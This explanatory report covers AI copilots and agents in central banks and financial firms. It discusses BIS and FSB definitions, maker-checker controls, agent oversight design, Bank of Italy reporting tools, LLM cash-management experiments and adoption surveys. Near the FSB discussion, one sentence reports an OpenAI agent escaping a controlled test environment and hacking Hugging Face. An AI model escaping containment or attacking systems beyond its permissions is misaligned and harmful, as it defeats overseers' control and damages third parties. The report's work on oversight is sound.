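# AI copilots, AI agents and human oversight in central banks and other financial institutions

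## What separates an AI copilot from an AI agent

Central banks, commercial banks and other financial institutions use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) tool. An AI copilot answers a person's request with text, code or analysis, and that person decides whether to use it. An AI agent receives a goal, chooses or carries out several steps towards it, and can act on other computer systems, for example by changing a ledger entry or sending a payment instruction. The same model can be used in either. Copilots and agents differ in how much happens before a person checks the work, and therefore in where an institution can still catch a mistake. Human oversight covers the ways people direct, check, limit or stop an AI system.

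Current copilots and agents both build on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code in response to an instruction. The model writes piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Most systems make this choice partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different answers at different times. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, attributes the appeal of LLMs for central banks to the large amount of text these banks read and write. Central banks use or explore these models for economic and monetary analysis, statistics, and the oversight of financial firms and payments.

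An LLM by itself only produces text, so it cannot query a database or make a payment unless someone connects it to a program that can. To use that program, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. Software that the institution controls reads the request, runs the program if the permissions allow it, and returns the result to the model as text.

A central bank manages a country's money. It sets a key interest rate, issues banknotes, holds foreign currency reserves, runs or oversees the systems through which banks pay one another, and in many countries supervises those banks. This involves a good deal of ordinary financial work, such as buying and selling bonds and currencies, where each deal must deliver the right amount to the right party on the right day. A workflow is the ordered set of steps an institution follows to complete such work, together with the people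 and systems responsible for each step. In a bond purchase, for example, a dealer agrees the trade and enters it into a system, a clerk in another department checks the entry against the seller's paperwork, and somebody else releases the money.

That division of labour follows an old banking control, the maker-checker rule, under which whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a tired employee's mistake does damage only if a colleague also misses it. The rule works only if the two people review the transaction independently, which matters once software takes over one of the two roles.

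### The two scenarios of BIS Bulletin No 100

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank and research centre owned by central banks. In April 2025, five of its staff members explained to central banks how copilots differ from agents in BIS Bulletin 100, *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, 2025). They were writing about staffing, and they used scenarios because nobody could say how far the technology would go. Their views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

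A copilot is a tool that responds to prompts in ordinary language and helps people with tasks such as writing software, summarising documents, drafting email and generating images. Inside a central bank, it might be a chatbot with extra training on the bank's own documents and policies, or a more specialised tool for financial data. It makes staff more effective and leaves them more time for complex work. In this scenario, people keep their jobs, though the jobs change somewhat.

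They define an agent as "an LLM capable of utilising a computer". They had in mind Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, OpenAI's Operator, Google DeepMind's Mariner, and Manus, all new or still in testing at the time. In the agent scenario, such systems replace people in specific, well-defined tasks "with minimal human oversight". One example is an agent that gathers economic data in real time, produces forecasts, updates them as new figures arrive, and keeps working when a data source changes. Another verifies the central bank's own transactions.

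In April 2025, the use of agents in central banks was still mostly a future prospect. Bell and colleagues reported that central banks already used copilots daily, while test versions of agents had given mixed results on tasks like booking a flight. They allowed a decade for agents to transform workflows. Their caution was reasonable at the time, but events have moved faster than they expected. Within eighteen months, an international body was issuing final guidance to banks on how to oversee agents.

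Bell and colleagues place copilots and agents on a continuum, along which copilots grow more capable and more independent until they become agents that replace many human functions. This seems right, but it makes the definition by computer use harder to apply, because many copilots already use other programs. Axios (2025) describes a chat interface at BMO Capital Markets, an investment bank, that lets bankers pull approved insights from research and deal databases in plain language. Answering them requires searching those databases, so on a loose reading this tool uses a computer too. Yet it only returns an answer, and hardly anyone would call it an agent, so the definition has to require more than the ability to look things up.

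### How the Financial Stability Board defines agentic AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international financial standard-setting bodies, and its guidance is non-binding. It published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026 and the final version in October. The draft's glossary defines agentic AI as systems designed to perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, "often making decisions and taking actions with limited human oversight". The draft also describes agents that independently plan, reason and carry out high-level goals, each made up of several tasks.

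Bell and colleagues define an agent as a language model with a computer to operate, while the FSB defines it as a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The two definitions mostly cover the same systems, but they differ in some cases. A language model that operates a computer but stops for permission before every click is an agent under Bell and colleagues' definition and a doubtful case under the FSB's. A system that plans and executes a long series of trades without a language model would fall outside Bell and colleagues' definition but could count as agentic for the FSB, which treats agentic AI as distinct from generative AI though able to incorporate it. In one of the FSB's examples, a financial institution pairs an agent with an LLM that supplies information about which steps to take, which suggests that the agent and the language model are separate components.

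The FSB's wording, even with the qualifier "often", links being agentic to limited oversight. This seems to imply that a bank could make a system less agentic by supervising it more closely, even though the system itself would be unchanged. The scenario in the Bulletin has the same problem because its description also includes minimal oversight. It is clearer to define an agent as a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems, and to treat the level of oversight as a separate choice. A bank can then ask how much oversight a given agent needs without the answer being built into the definition.

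Usage in the field is looser than either definition. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) prompted ChatGPT's reasoning model to test whether a generative AI agent could do the work of a cash manager. The abstract concludes that general-purpose language models could automate routine cash-management tasks, perhaps cutting costs and making better use of the money banks need during the day. That may well be true, but a model that answers prompts about payments is giving advice. Under the definition above, it becomes an agent when software passes its decisions on to a payment system, and an experiment with prompts cannot show how safely that would work.

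### Four differences that matter for oversight

Because the label is so unreliable, it helps to check four things about a particular tool: who starts each step, who holds access to the institution's systems, whether the output is a draft or a changed record, and when a person first sees that output.

With a copilot, a person starts every step. An economist asks for a summary, reads it, asks for a chart, and then asks for a different one. The economist keeps track of the overall plan. With an agent, a person states the goal, and the result of one step triggers the next. For example, a forecasting agent updates its forecast when new data arrive, without anyone asking it to.

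Access is a less visible difference and probably a more important one. A copilot's user posts the ledger entry from their own account, with the permissions the institution has given them. An agent needs permissions to act with. The FSB's draft therefore recommends individual identifiers for agents, so that staff can tell which one did what, and the principle of "least privilege", which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

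Copilots and agents also differ in what they produce. A copilot's draft has no effect until somebody uses it, while an agent can change records that other people and programs rely on without checking where they came from. Axios reports that BMO, in addition to its chat interface, has a system that reads bankers' inboxes and automatically updates their buyer logs, which track who might buy a company and how far the talks have got. This saves bankers hours of manual tracking. It is modest automation, far from the planning of high-level goals that the FSB has in mind. Even so, if the system misreads an email, the log is wrong before any banker has looked at it, whereas a wrong answer in the chat window doesn't change any records.

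Copilots and agents also differ in when a person first sees the work. A copilot's user sees the output before it has any effect. With an agent, a person may first see the output at a planned stop during the task, after the task is over, or never, if staff check only a sample. As a result, Bell and colleagues note in a footnote, people who work with copilots can notice and report bad data as they go, while an agent might not recover on its own from a routine problem such as a formatting error or a dead weblink.

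These four things tend to occur together because three of them depend on access. If a tool cannot write to any system, its output remains a draft, and a person has to move it to wherever it will take effect and has a chance to read it first. If the tool has permission to write, these steps become optional. The forecasting agent is a partial exception. It could run for weeks without permission to change a ledger and still put numbers nobody has read in front of a policy committee, if the committee's briefing draws on its forecasts automatically. But the shared forecast file is itself a record, and the agent can write to it. For an institution unsure about what it has bought, the list of things the tool has permission to change is a better guide than the product's name.

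### One check, done both ways

Bell and colleagues use the same task, verifying a central bank's transactions, in both of their scenarios. The copilot version is called the "deal backing check", and the agent version extends it by verifying the transactions automatically. Details vary between institutions, and those below are invented for illustration.

A central bank buys $50 million of US government bonds for its reserves. The dealer who agreed the purchase enters it in the deal system, and the seller sends a written confirmation. Someone then has to check that the confirmation matches the entry on bond, amount, price, account and settlement date (the day the bonds and money change hands). In this case, the dealer entered a settlement date of 14 May, but the confirmation gives 15 May.

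| Stage | With a copilot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A clerk opens the deal and asks the copilot to compare the two documents | The arrival of a new deal in the system starts the agent |
| Documents | The clerk supplies the entry and the confirmation | The agent fetches the entry from the deal system and looks for the confirmation in a mailbox, by tool calls |
| Comparison | The copilot replies that everything agrees except the settlement date | The agent finds the same mismatch |
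| Mismatch | The clerk reads both documents and sends the entry back to the dealer | The agent refers the deal to a clerk or, if its permissions stretch that far, changes the date itself |
| Deals that match | The clerk marks each one as verified | The agent marks each one as verified |
| First human look | Before the mark goes on the record | Afterwards, in a list of exceptions or a sample |

Both versions can work well on this deal. The agent is faster, which is the reason to use it on a day with two hundred deals. The difference matters when a deal looks fine but isn't. Suppose the central bank bought the same bond from the same seller twice that day, and the comparison uses the confirmation for the wrong purchase. The clerk using the copilot chose the documents and has them open, so they may notice that the reference numbers differ. The agent records the deal as "verified", and everyone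 later in the workflow takes that as fact.

The maker-checker rule applies to the row about mismatches, where the agent is the checker. If the agent only marks deals or refers them, a human dealer made the entry and the agent checked it. If the agent is also allowed to correct the date, it makes part of the entry that it then approves, which the rule forbids. A well-meaning software engineer could add that permission in an afternoon, with no visible change to the agent. Agents, like clerks, therefore have to be kept from both verifying and amending the same entry.

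Using a second agent as the checker would formally provide the two parties that the four-eyes rule requires. But the rule works because the two parties tend not to make the same mistake at the same time. Two clerks who misread a date usually do so for different reasons and on different days, whereas two copies of one model may well misread the same smudged document in the same way. A bank would therefore have to show that its two agents err independently before counting them as two parties.

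The FSB's June draft included the idea of adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB dropped this from its final guidance of 15 October 2026 and told firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That seems a better starting point for the deal check. An agent told to "verify every deal by six o'clock" may need written instructions to leave a deal open at six if it has no confirmation, which an experienced clerk would already know to do.

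The FSB suggested in its draft that institutions restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction. It also suggested requiring human approval or dual authorisation (two separate approvals) above a certain value. In the bond example, someone in the settlement team would still have to release the 50 million dollars. This protects the money if that person checks the deal, but less so if they only look for the word "verified" before releasing it.

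### How oversight can be both minimal and crucial

In their agent scenario, Bell and colleagues describe agents working with minimal human oversight. In apparent contradiction, they write in the same paragraph that human oversight "will remain crucial" and that agents still need a "human in the loop". An agent saves little labour if a person has to follow it closely, but if nobody does, it is hard to see what the crucial oversight would consist of.

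The two claims are consistent only if they concern different parts of the work. People can almost stop overseeing individual steps if they instead oversee the goals the agent receives, the limits on what it may do, and the results it produces. There is decent evidence that the Bulletin means something like this. It gives humans the role of interpreting findings and making high-level decisions, which is a different job from approving individual deals. It also says that institutions will have to build governance measures into the design of agents beforehand, and it expects staff to move towards supervising.

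"Human in the loop" is a poor name for this arrangement. In the FSB's draft, and in most writing on the subject, it means that a person approves every decision, which people no longer do in the agent scenario. Bell and colleagues describe something closer to what the FSB calls "human-in-command" oversight, where people decide how much autonomy a system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect. The FSB intends this form of oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

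In the deal check, staff attention could move to the work before and after the agent runs. Beforehand, a manager decides what counts as a match, such as whether a price may differ in the fifth decimal place, and what should happen when no confirmation arrives. The manager also sets limits. The agent may mark deals but not amend them, it has no access to the payment system, and it must refer any deal above a chosen size. Afterwards, staff go through the exceptions and re-check a sample of the deals the agent passed. Nobody has to watch the two hundred comparisons. But if the central bank skips all of these steps, its oversight is only minimal, and the second half of the Bulletin's claim is false there.

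Checking an agent's results is worse than checking its steps at stopping individual errors, but it can still show staff that the agent has a problem. Suppose the agent handles 200 deals a day and reaches a wrong verdict on one in a hundred, or two a day. Staff re-check a random tenth of its verdicts and catch every error in that sample. On average they find one wrong verdict every five days and miss nine out of ten, so this is a poor way to stop a particular bad deal. Over twenty working days, however, the agent makes about forty errors, and the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9^40, or roughly 1.5%. Staff will therefore almost certainly learn of the problem within a month.

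Checking an agent's results after it acts suits errors that an institution can tolerate finding late, such as a wrong entry in a buyer log. It may not suit a large payment to the wrong account, since getting the money back can depend on the recipient's goodwill. In such cases a person has to check the step before the agent takes it, which brings back, for that step, the human review that the agent was meant to remove.

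In its final guidance, the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, CNA reports. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft and growing interest among financial institutions. Policymakers had also been alarmed in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

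An agent's goals and limits are written in advance, so they can become outdated. The final guidance, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), includes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent that could only read the mailbox in March but can send from it in June is, for oversight purposes, a different agent. If nobody revisits the limits in between, people will be overseeing it with limits written for what it could do in March.

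### A copilot whose suggestions everyone accepts

A copilot can also end up working like an agent. Suppose the clerk in the earlier example stops opening the documents after some months in which the copilot has nearly always been right. Two hundred times a day, the copilot replies "all fields agree" and the clerk marks the deal as verified. The clerk still formally approves each deal, but the model's answer determines the outcome. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

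If the tool is wrong on a share *p* of the deals and the person catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of deals with a wrong verdict on the record is *p* × (1 − *c*). In the same invented example, the tool gives two wrong answers a day, so a clerk who catches nine in ten lets one error through every five days. If the clerk catches none, *c* is zero, the share is *p*, and two errors get through every day, as they would with an agent that nobody reviews. That is worse than the result for the agent in the previous section, where somebody re-checked a sample.

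A clerk who accepts everything may still be doing the job properly. If the copilot is right 99 times in a hundred, a perfectly careful reviewer will accept 99 suggestions in a hundred, and will look much like a careless one in the log. A high acceptance rate therefore proves little about whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong suggestion, which is what matters. The FSB describes meaningful oversight in roughly these terms, saying that people need the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. In the draft's advice on agents, it also tells institutions to investigate reviewers who consistently approve recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and that advice applies just as well to copilots.

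Even when the clerk is inattentive, the copilot differs from an agent in some respects. It has no permissions of its own, so it cannot amend a deal or write to the seller. It also works no faster than the clerk can click, which limits how many errors can build up in an afternoon, and the clerk can start paying attention again at any time. However, the record carries the clerk's name as evidence of a check that never took place. The settlement team would probably be somewhat suspicious of an agent's "verified", at least in the first year, but it has no reason to doubt a colleague's.

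## How an agent carries out a multistep task

A language model writes one reply and stops. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside a program that calls it repeatedly, each time passing it a record of the task so far, known as the context. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so it can't use information from earlier steps unless the context includes it.

Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from France's national computer science institute, divides the resulting cycle into perceiving the environment, planning actions, executing them and reflecting on the outcome. The deal check, again with invented details, illustrates this cycle in slightly smaller steps.

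1. The agent receives its goal, which is to verify every purchase and refer any that do not match. The program puts this in the context, along with a list of the tools the model may call.
2. The model writes a plan. For each deal, it will fetch the entry, find the confirmation and compare the two.
3. The model writes a tool call to search the mailbox for the deal's reference number, and the program runs the search.
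4. The program adds the result to the context and calls the model again. No message has that number.
5. The model revises its plan and searches by the seller's name and the amount instead. This time a confirmation turns up.
6. The model compares the documents, marks or refers the deal, and carries on until no deals remain. Then it stops.

The revision in step 5 shows the main advantage of an agent over an ordinary script, which would have stopped at the empty search unless its programmer had foreseen one. The same revision can also bring the wrong confirmation into the comparison.

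Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, a survey of how developers build agents, reduce the cycle to two operations that repeat. Write *C*ₖ for the context after *k* steps, *g* for the goal and *t* for the tools:

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ(*C*ₖ, *g*, *t*)

*C*ₖ₊₁ = *a*′ₖ(*C*ₖ, *y*ₖ₊₁, *g*, *t*)

In the top line, the agent takes an action *a* and gets an output *y*. The action can be reasoning, a tool call or a look back at earlier steps. In the bottom line, a separate operation *a*′ updates the context with that output. Before each round, the program checks a stop condition, which can depend on the context and the number of steps so far.

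Updating the context is a separate operation because the program does not have to copy the output in full. After a hundred deals, the context may be very long, and the program may replace the early part with a summary. If the summary leaves out that deal 37 had no confirmation, the model cannot use that fact in later steps or mention it in its final report.

Without a step limit, an agent that cannot find a confirmation might keep rewording its search indefinitely. A limit of twenty steps per deal would solve this, provided the program also tells someone that the deal is unfinished. Zhao and colleagues treat compulsory approvals as constraints the agent cannot bypass, rather than as actions the model can choose.

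### Fixed sequences and self-directed agents

The formula does not specify who picks the action at each step. In a fixed sequence, a developer picks every action in advance, and the program calls the model only at set points, for example to summarise a table. In a self-directed agent, the model picks each next action after reading the last result. When a task goes well, the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both start from a goal and return a finished piece of work.

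An agent that follows a fixed sequence is much easier to test than one that chooses its own steps. A fixed sequence of ten steps has one path, which a tester can follow from end to end. If a model can choose among three actions at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible paths, and a bank will have tried very few of them before the agent starts work. But the self-directed agent can get past an obstacle that nobody anticipated. Developers can also combine the two by fixing the order of the steps and letting the model choose at a few points.

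A bank should therefore be wary of giving an agent more freedom than the task needs. Asaad (2026), in *Evolution of Financial AI*, argues that newer methods are not always better in finance. A decision-tree model trained on past repayments may score loan applicants better than an LLM, whereas examining a company before an acquisition may require an agent that can coordinate many steps of analysis. One way to decide how much freedom a task needs is to ask whether each step depends on what the previous one found. This is mostly not the case for a monthly inflation report, but it often is for an acquisition, where an unexplained loan in the accounts leads the analyst to look for the lender.

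### The Bank of Italy's Inflation Reporter

In *Agentic AI* (2026), Giuseppe Bruno, who leads a generative AI team at the Bank of Italy, examines whether agents could streamline the preparation of policy briefings. The paper, No 1001 in the bank's Occasional Papers series, presents two simple systems based on open-source tools.

The Inflation Reporter covers Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Two language models do different jobs in it. Bruno used ChatGPT to design and develop the software. The finished application then runs by itself and uses LLaMA, a model that anyone can download, to write the summary. It passes the data through four stages, each of which he calls an agent:

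- Ingest fetches monthly figures for year-on-year inflation from the European Central Bank's (ECB) data portal.
- Validate looks for missing values and outliers.
- Analyse identifies trends and differences between the countries.
- Compose produces charts, tables and a written brief.

The system ties every output to its exact data source and a timestamp, and keeps monthly snapshots of the data and the text. Statistical offices revise their figures, so someone who asks in June why the March brief gave a certain number can check the figures as they stood in March.

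Bruno reports a sample briefing in which inflation in all four countries is between 2% and 3% in late 2025, with Spain near the top and France near the bottom. But Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put annual inflation in October 2025 at 0.8% in France and 1.3% in Italy. LLaMA may have misdescribed correct data, or the error may have arisen earlier or in the retelling. Comparing the briefing with the numbers in the stored snapshot would quickly settle the question.

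None of the four stages checks what the model writes. Validate checks the data beforehand, and Compose comes last, so the system would not catch a false sentence about correct data. Bruno includes editorial review in his description of a typical briefing pipeline, but the Inflation Reporter has no such stage. He intends it to support economists' judgement, not replace it, but does not say when an economist reads the draft. He also gives no error rate and no comparison with briefs written by economists, so the sample shows that the system can produce a brief, but not how often its briefs are correct.

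The sample also names food and services as the main drivers of inflation, which an overall inflation rate cannot show. Either the application fetched separate rates for food and services, or the model based the explanation on its training data. A reader of the brief would want to know which source it came from.

### The Financial Stability Index with one sign reversed

Bruno's other system condenses the condition of Italian banks into a single number. With ChatGPT's help, he chose four indicators:

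- bad loans as a share of all loans;
- core capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses, relative to the riskiness of the bank's assets;
- liquidity, meaning cash and easily sold assets relative to the money that might leave in a month of stress;
- a measure of risk taken from financial markets.

Because the indicators come in different units, the system standardises them. The usual method is to subtract an indicator's average and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays from that average. A score of zero is then average, and +2 is unusually high. The index is a weighted average of the scores, with 30% each on bad loans and core capital and 20% each on liquidity and market risk. Index values between −1 and +1 indicate normal stability, values below −2 indicate systemic stress, and values above +2 indicate exceptional resilience.

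Since a high index means resilience, capital and liquidity have to count positively, and bad loans and market risk negatively. Bruno gives the weights and the bands in his policy brief on the paper, but not the signs. A formula that fits the bands would be:

Index = −0.3 × bad loans + 0.3 × capital + 0.2 × liquidity − 0.2 × market risk

Take a fictional crisis in which bad loans and market risk are high and banks are short of capital and liquidity. Suppose whoever wrote the code forgot the minus sign on bad loans.

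| Indicator | Standardised value | Contribution with the right signs | Contribution with the bad-loan sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | +3.0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Core capital | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Liquidity | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Market risk | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Index | | −2.2 | −0.4 |

With the correct signs, the index is −2.2, which indicates systemic stress. Reversing one sign changes it to −0.4, well within the normal band. A check for missing values or outliers would not detect this error.

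Reversing a sign moves the index by twice the weight times the indicator's value, which here is 2 × 0.3 × 3, or 1.8. In a quiet month with bad loans at +0.2, the same mistake moves it by only 0.12. The error is hard to notice in ordinary times, which is probably when staff would test the system, and it grows as banks get into trouble. Running the code on data from a past crisis should expose it.

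Even a correct index can hide a serious problem in one indicator. If bad loans are at +3 and every other indicator is average, the index is −0.9, which counts as normal. An average moves less than its parts, so the index falls below −2 only if several indicators are very bad at the same time.

The system then passes a chart of the index, with some explanatory text, to LLaVA, a model that can read images, which writes the commentary. Bruno reports that LLaVA identified the main trends, peaks and troughs. It could describe a chart of the index with the reversed sign just as accurately, so the commentary does not check the calculation. However, a fluent paragraph about stable banks may make the number look better supported than it is.

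### Whether the Bank of Italy systems are agents

Bruno lists three features of agentic systems. They break a high-level objective into smaller tasks and carry these out with little human intervention, work with outside tools under changing conditions, and adapt by selecting tools and revising their strategy. The Inflation Reporter runs unattended and draws on an outside database, but its developer divided the work into stages in advance, and Bruno doesn't describe the language model choosing a tool or changing the order of the stages. As he describes it, LLaMA writes text at the end of the process, and ordinary code could handle the rest.

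"Agent" is therefore a loose term for the Inflation Reporter, and even looser for each of its four stages. "Operator" is a better term, taken from Aldasoro and Desai's five-level scale for payment systems, which runs from tool through assistant, operator and actor to agent. An operator carries out a predefined workflow without waiting for a person to start it, which describes the Inflation Reporter well.

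A fixed sequence suits this job because reporting that a figure is missing is better than substituting another one. Suppose the French figure is missing for one month. A fixed sequence can stop there or leave a gap. A self-directed agent might instead use France's national consumer price index, which measures inflation slightly differently from the harmonised index that the ECB publishes for all four countries. The brief would then have no gap, but the French figure would not be comparable with the others.

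### A language model as cash manager

The Bank of Italy systems rely little on a model's judgement about what to do next. Aldasoro and Desai tested this kind of judgement in a setting where a bad choice costs money.

The setting is a real-time gross settlement system, in which banks make large payments to one another immediately and one at a time, using money held at the central bank. A bank can get this money by pledging securities to the central bank or by waiting for other banks to pay it. Its cash manager decides how much money to raise against securities in the morning and how quickly to release payments during the day. If the bank raises too little, its payments queue, and if it raises too much, it ties up securities that could have earned something elsewhere.

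Aldasoro and Desai asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to pretend to be a cash manager. They described three situations, each in a few sentences, and asked what it would do. They ran each situation in ten separate sessions so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

| Situation | What the model usually chose | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment possible in the next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
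| $10 available; payments of $1 and $2 waiting; a 90% chance of receiving $2; a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period | Send the $1 and hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Money to secure before a day of three periods, with uncertain payments in and out | Secure $5 | 8 of 10 |

With only ten runs, a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). When the answers to the two harder questions varied, they tended to be more cautious.

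In the simplest situation, the model's choices hardly changed as Aldasoro and Desai lowered the chance of the urgent payment step by step from 50% to 0.1%. The model still delayed the two small payments in every run at 0.5%, in nine of ten at 0.25% and in seven of ten at 0.1%. They read this as a clear precautionary motive, but it could also mean that the model largely ignores the probability. If *p* is the chance of the urgent payment, *D* the cost of delaying it and *c* the cost of delaying the two small ones, waiting makes sense only when *pD* > *c*. *D* therefore has to be more than twice *c* at 50%, and more than 200 times *c* at 0.5%.

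The prompt gave no costs, so nobody can show that the answer was wrong in either direction. Aldasoro and Desai credit the model with inferring the stakes from a bare description, whereas in reinforcement learning, an older approach that trains a system by trial and error, designers have to enter the costs as numbers. The drawback for a bank is that its staff need explicit costs to calculate the best choice and compare the system's answer with it.

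In the question with payments of $1 and $2, the bank can certainly cover the urgent payment if it sends nothing. If it sends either payment alone, it falls short only when the incoming $2 fails to arrive and the urgent request comes, a chance of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If it sends both, it falls short whenever the urgent request comes, which is half the time. The model chose to send the $1, which carried the same 5% risk as sending the $2 but paid off less, although any shortfall would be a dollar smaller. It also proposed holding the $2 payment until it saw whether the incoming money arrived. If the money arrived and the bank then released the $2, it would have $9 left, a dollar too little for the urgent payment. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's choice is not fully optimal.

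For the three-period day, the model had to decide how much money to secure at a cost of 1.5%. The bank had a $5 payment due in the first period and a 90% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. In each of those periods, it also had a 99% chance of receiving $5. In the third, it had to send any remaining payments, borrowing at a higher rate if necessary. The model chose to secure $5 and estimated the probability of having to borrow at 0.00045.

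That figure is about forty times too low. A bank that starts with $5 can cover the urgent payment only if both incoming payments arrive, so its chance of a shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%. The model's choice is still sensible with the correct figure, because securing another $5 would cost 7.5 cents, while the shortfall it prevents would cost about 0.7 cents on average, assuming a borrowing rate of 5%. Someone who checked only the answer would miss the error, and someone who used the stated probability elsewhere, say to set a limit on borrowing, could be badly misled.

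### What the cash-management experiment cannot show

In these three tests, the model made no tool calls. The researchers listed the queued payments and the likelihood of each in the prompt. A real cash manager has to estimate that 99% from past payments, and may get it wrong on the days when it matters most.

In a further test that did involve a full cycle, Aldasoro and Desai gave ChatGPT's Agent mode an online form with multiple-choice questions about cash management. It opened the form, worked through every question and submitted the answers without help. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent had to choose whether to process, defer, verify or flag them, and it tended to ask for human intervention. This is encouraging, but the questions drew attention to the odd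 payments and offered "flag" as an answer, and wrong answers would have had no consequences. Spotting a suspicious payment among thousands of ordinary ones, without being prompted, is harder.

In a later policy brief, Aldasoro and Desai call the main experiments "assistant-level", meaning that the model proposes an action and people execute or override it. They also softened the working paper's conclusion about automating routine cash management to one that better fits the evidence. In the abstract of the journal version, they write that such models may assist with routine decisions and help prepare the way for specialised systems that automate "bounded tasks".

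The experiment's largest omission is the behaviour of other banks. Its prompt gives a fixed chance of receiving money, but in a real payment system that chance depends on what other cash managers do, and they may be running the same model. Holding back payments can look prudent for one bank but bring payments to a halt if every bank does it. Suppose two banks each owe the other $5, and each has an agent that holds back payments whenever an urgent request might come. Each agent acts on a 99% chance of receiving $5, but neither bank receives anything because both are waiting.

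Aldasoro and Desai recognise this, and recommend simulations with several agents before any system-wide use. Danisman, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since studied such interactions in *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*. Financial stability simulations by Panetti (2026) at the ECB already give some reason to expect surprises. Reinforcement-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, while LLMs were less prone to runs but behaved in varied ways that were hard to predict. The simulations covered runs, not payment queues, so they don't show whether cash-management agents would all hold back payments at once. They do suggest that ten consistent answers from a model tested alone are a poor guide to how it will behave among other agents.

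## What institutions have automated and what they gained

The cash-management experiments put no bank's money at risk. In live use, central banks rely mainly on copilots and are still testing agents. Nearly a quarter of the financial firms in one large survey say they have moved agents past the pilot stage. Both groups' gains are hard to establish because most of the figures come from the institutions themselves or from companies that sell the tools.

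### Copilots and data agents in central banks

In most of the central bank uses that Araujo and colleagues list in their March 2026 overview, a person decides what to do next. Danmarks Nationalbank uses language models to track which skills employers want in job advertisements. The Bundesbank has an internal tool that classifies documents, and the Central Bank of Chile trained a model in Spanish to track and summarise the law on payments. Araujo and colleagues describe such use as growing but "often still experimental".

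The European Central Bank and the Bank of Thailand have each built a chain of agents that fetches statistics. If someone asks for last year's inflation rate in Germany and Thailand, one component fills in the year, another splits the question by country, and another writes the database requests. Others can check the quality of the result and write the answer. Each chain completes several steps without human help, but it is closer to a copilot in what it has permission to change, because it only reads data and replies.

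Few institutions measure whether readers like the output. Researchers at the Bank of Italy did so by comparing summaries written by a language model with summaries written by people. Readers with more education, and those who already knew the bank's *Economic Bulletin*, tended to prefer the human versions. A central bank's own economists belong to both groups, so the result is slightly discouraging for internal use.

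Surveys of central banks give a mixed account of how far they have adopted AI. The Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a forum of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members in 2024 and again in early 2026. Araujo and colleagues report from the preliminary 2026 results that most central banks now have recommendations on using AI and a structure for governing it, but a bank can have both while its staff hardly use AI. In October 2026, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026) still described AI as "gaining significant interest" because of its potential.

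The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank for central banks, surveyed a working group of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion between them, NDTV reports. More than 60% of respondents said that AI did not yet support their core operations, and those that did use it mostly summarised data or scanned markets, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. With only ten banks, one different answer would change that share by about ten percentage points. The banks that were most advanced in using AI were also the most cautious about its risks.

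Central bank economists report a larger effect. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. This is compatible with the ten banks' answers, because an economist may use a copilot every day to write code and summarise papers at a bank that would not use AI in managing its foreign reserves.

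In November 2026, Robert Mudida, director of research at the Central Bank of Kenya, told allAfrica that the bank was exploring AI agents for areas such as payments and would keep human oversight of their decisions. He saw "great opportunities but also great dangers" and said the bank was going slowly. The bank is exploring more than 300 AI applications in total and testing a new chatbot. Its researchers already use AI for nowcasting, which means estimating the current state of the economy before the official figures arrive, and pass the results to the committee that sets interest rates.

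### How many financial firms use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) gives the most detailed count of agents in finance. It draws on questionnaires completed by 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Its definition of agentic AI is similar to the one above in requiring a goal, several steps and tool calls, but it does not require that the system be able to change anything.

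Of these firms, 52% reported active adoption, but the Centre counts pilots as adoption. Only 23%, or about 80 firms, said they were "scaling" agents or "transforming" their organisation with them. The shares differ somewhat by type and size of firm:

| Firms | Piloting agents | Scaling or transforming | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Fintechs | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Traditional institutions | 24% | 23% | 53% |
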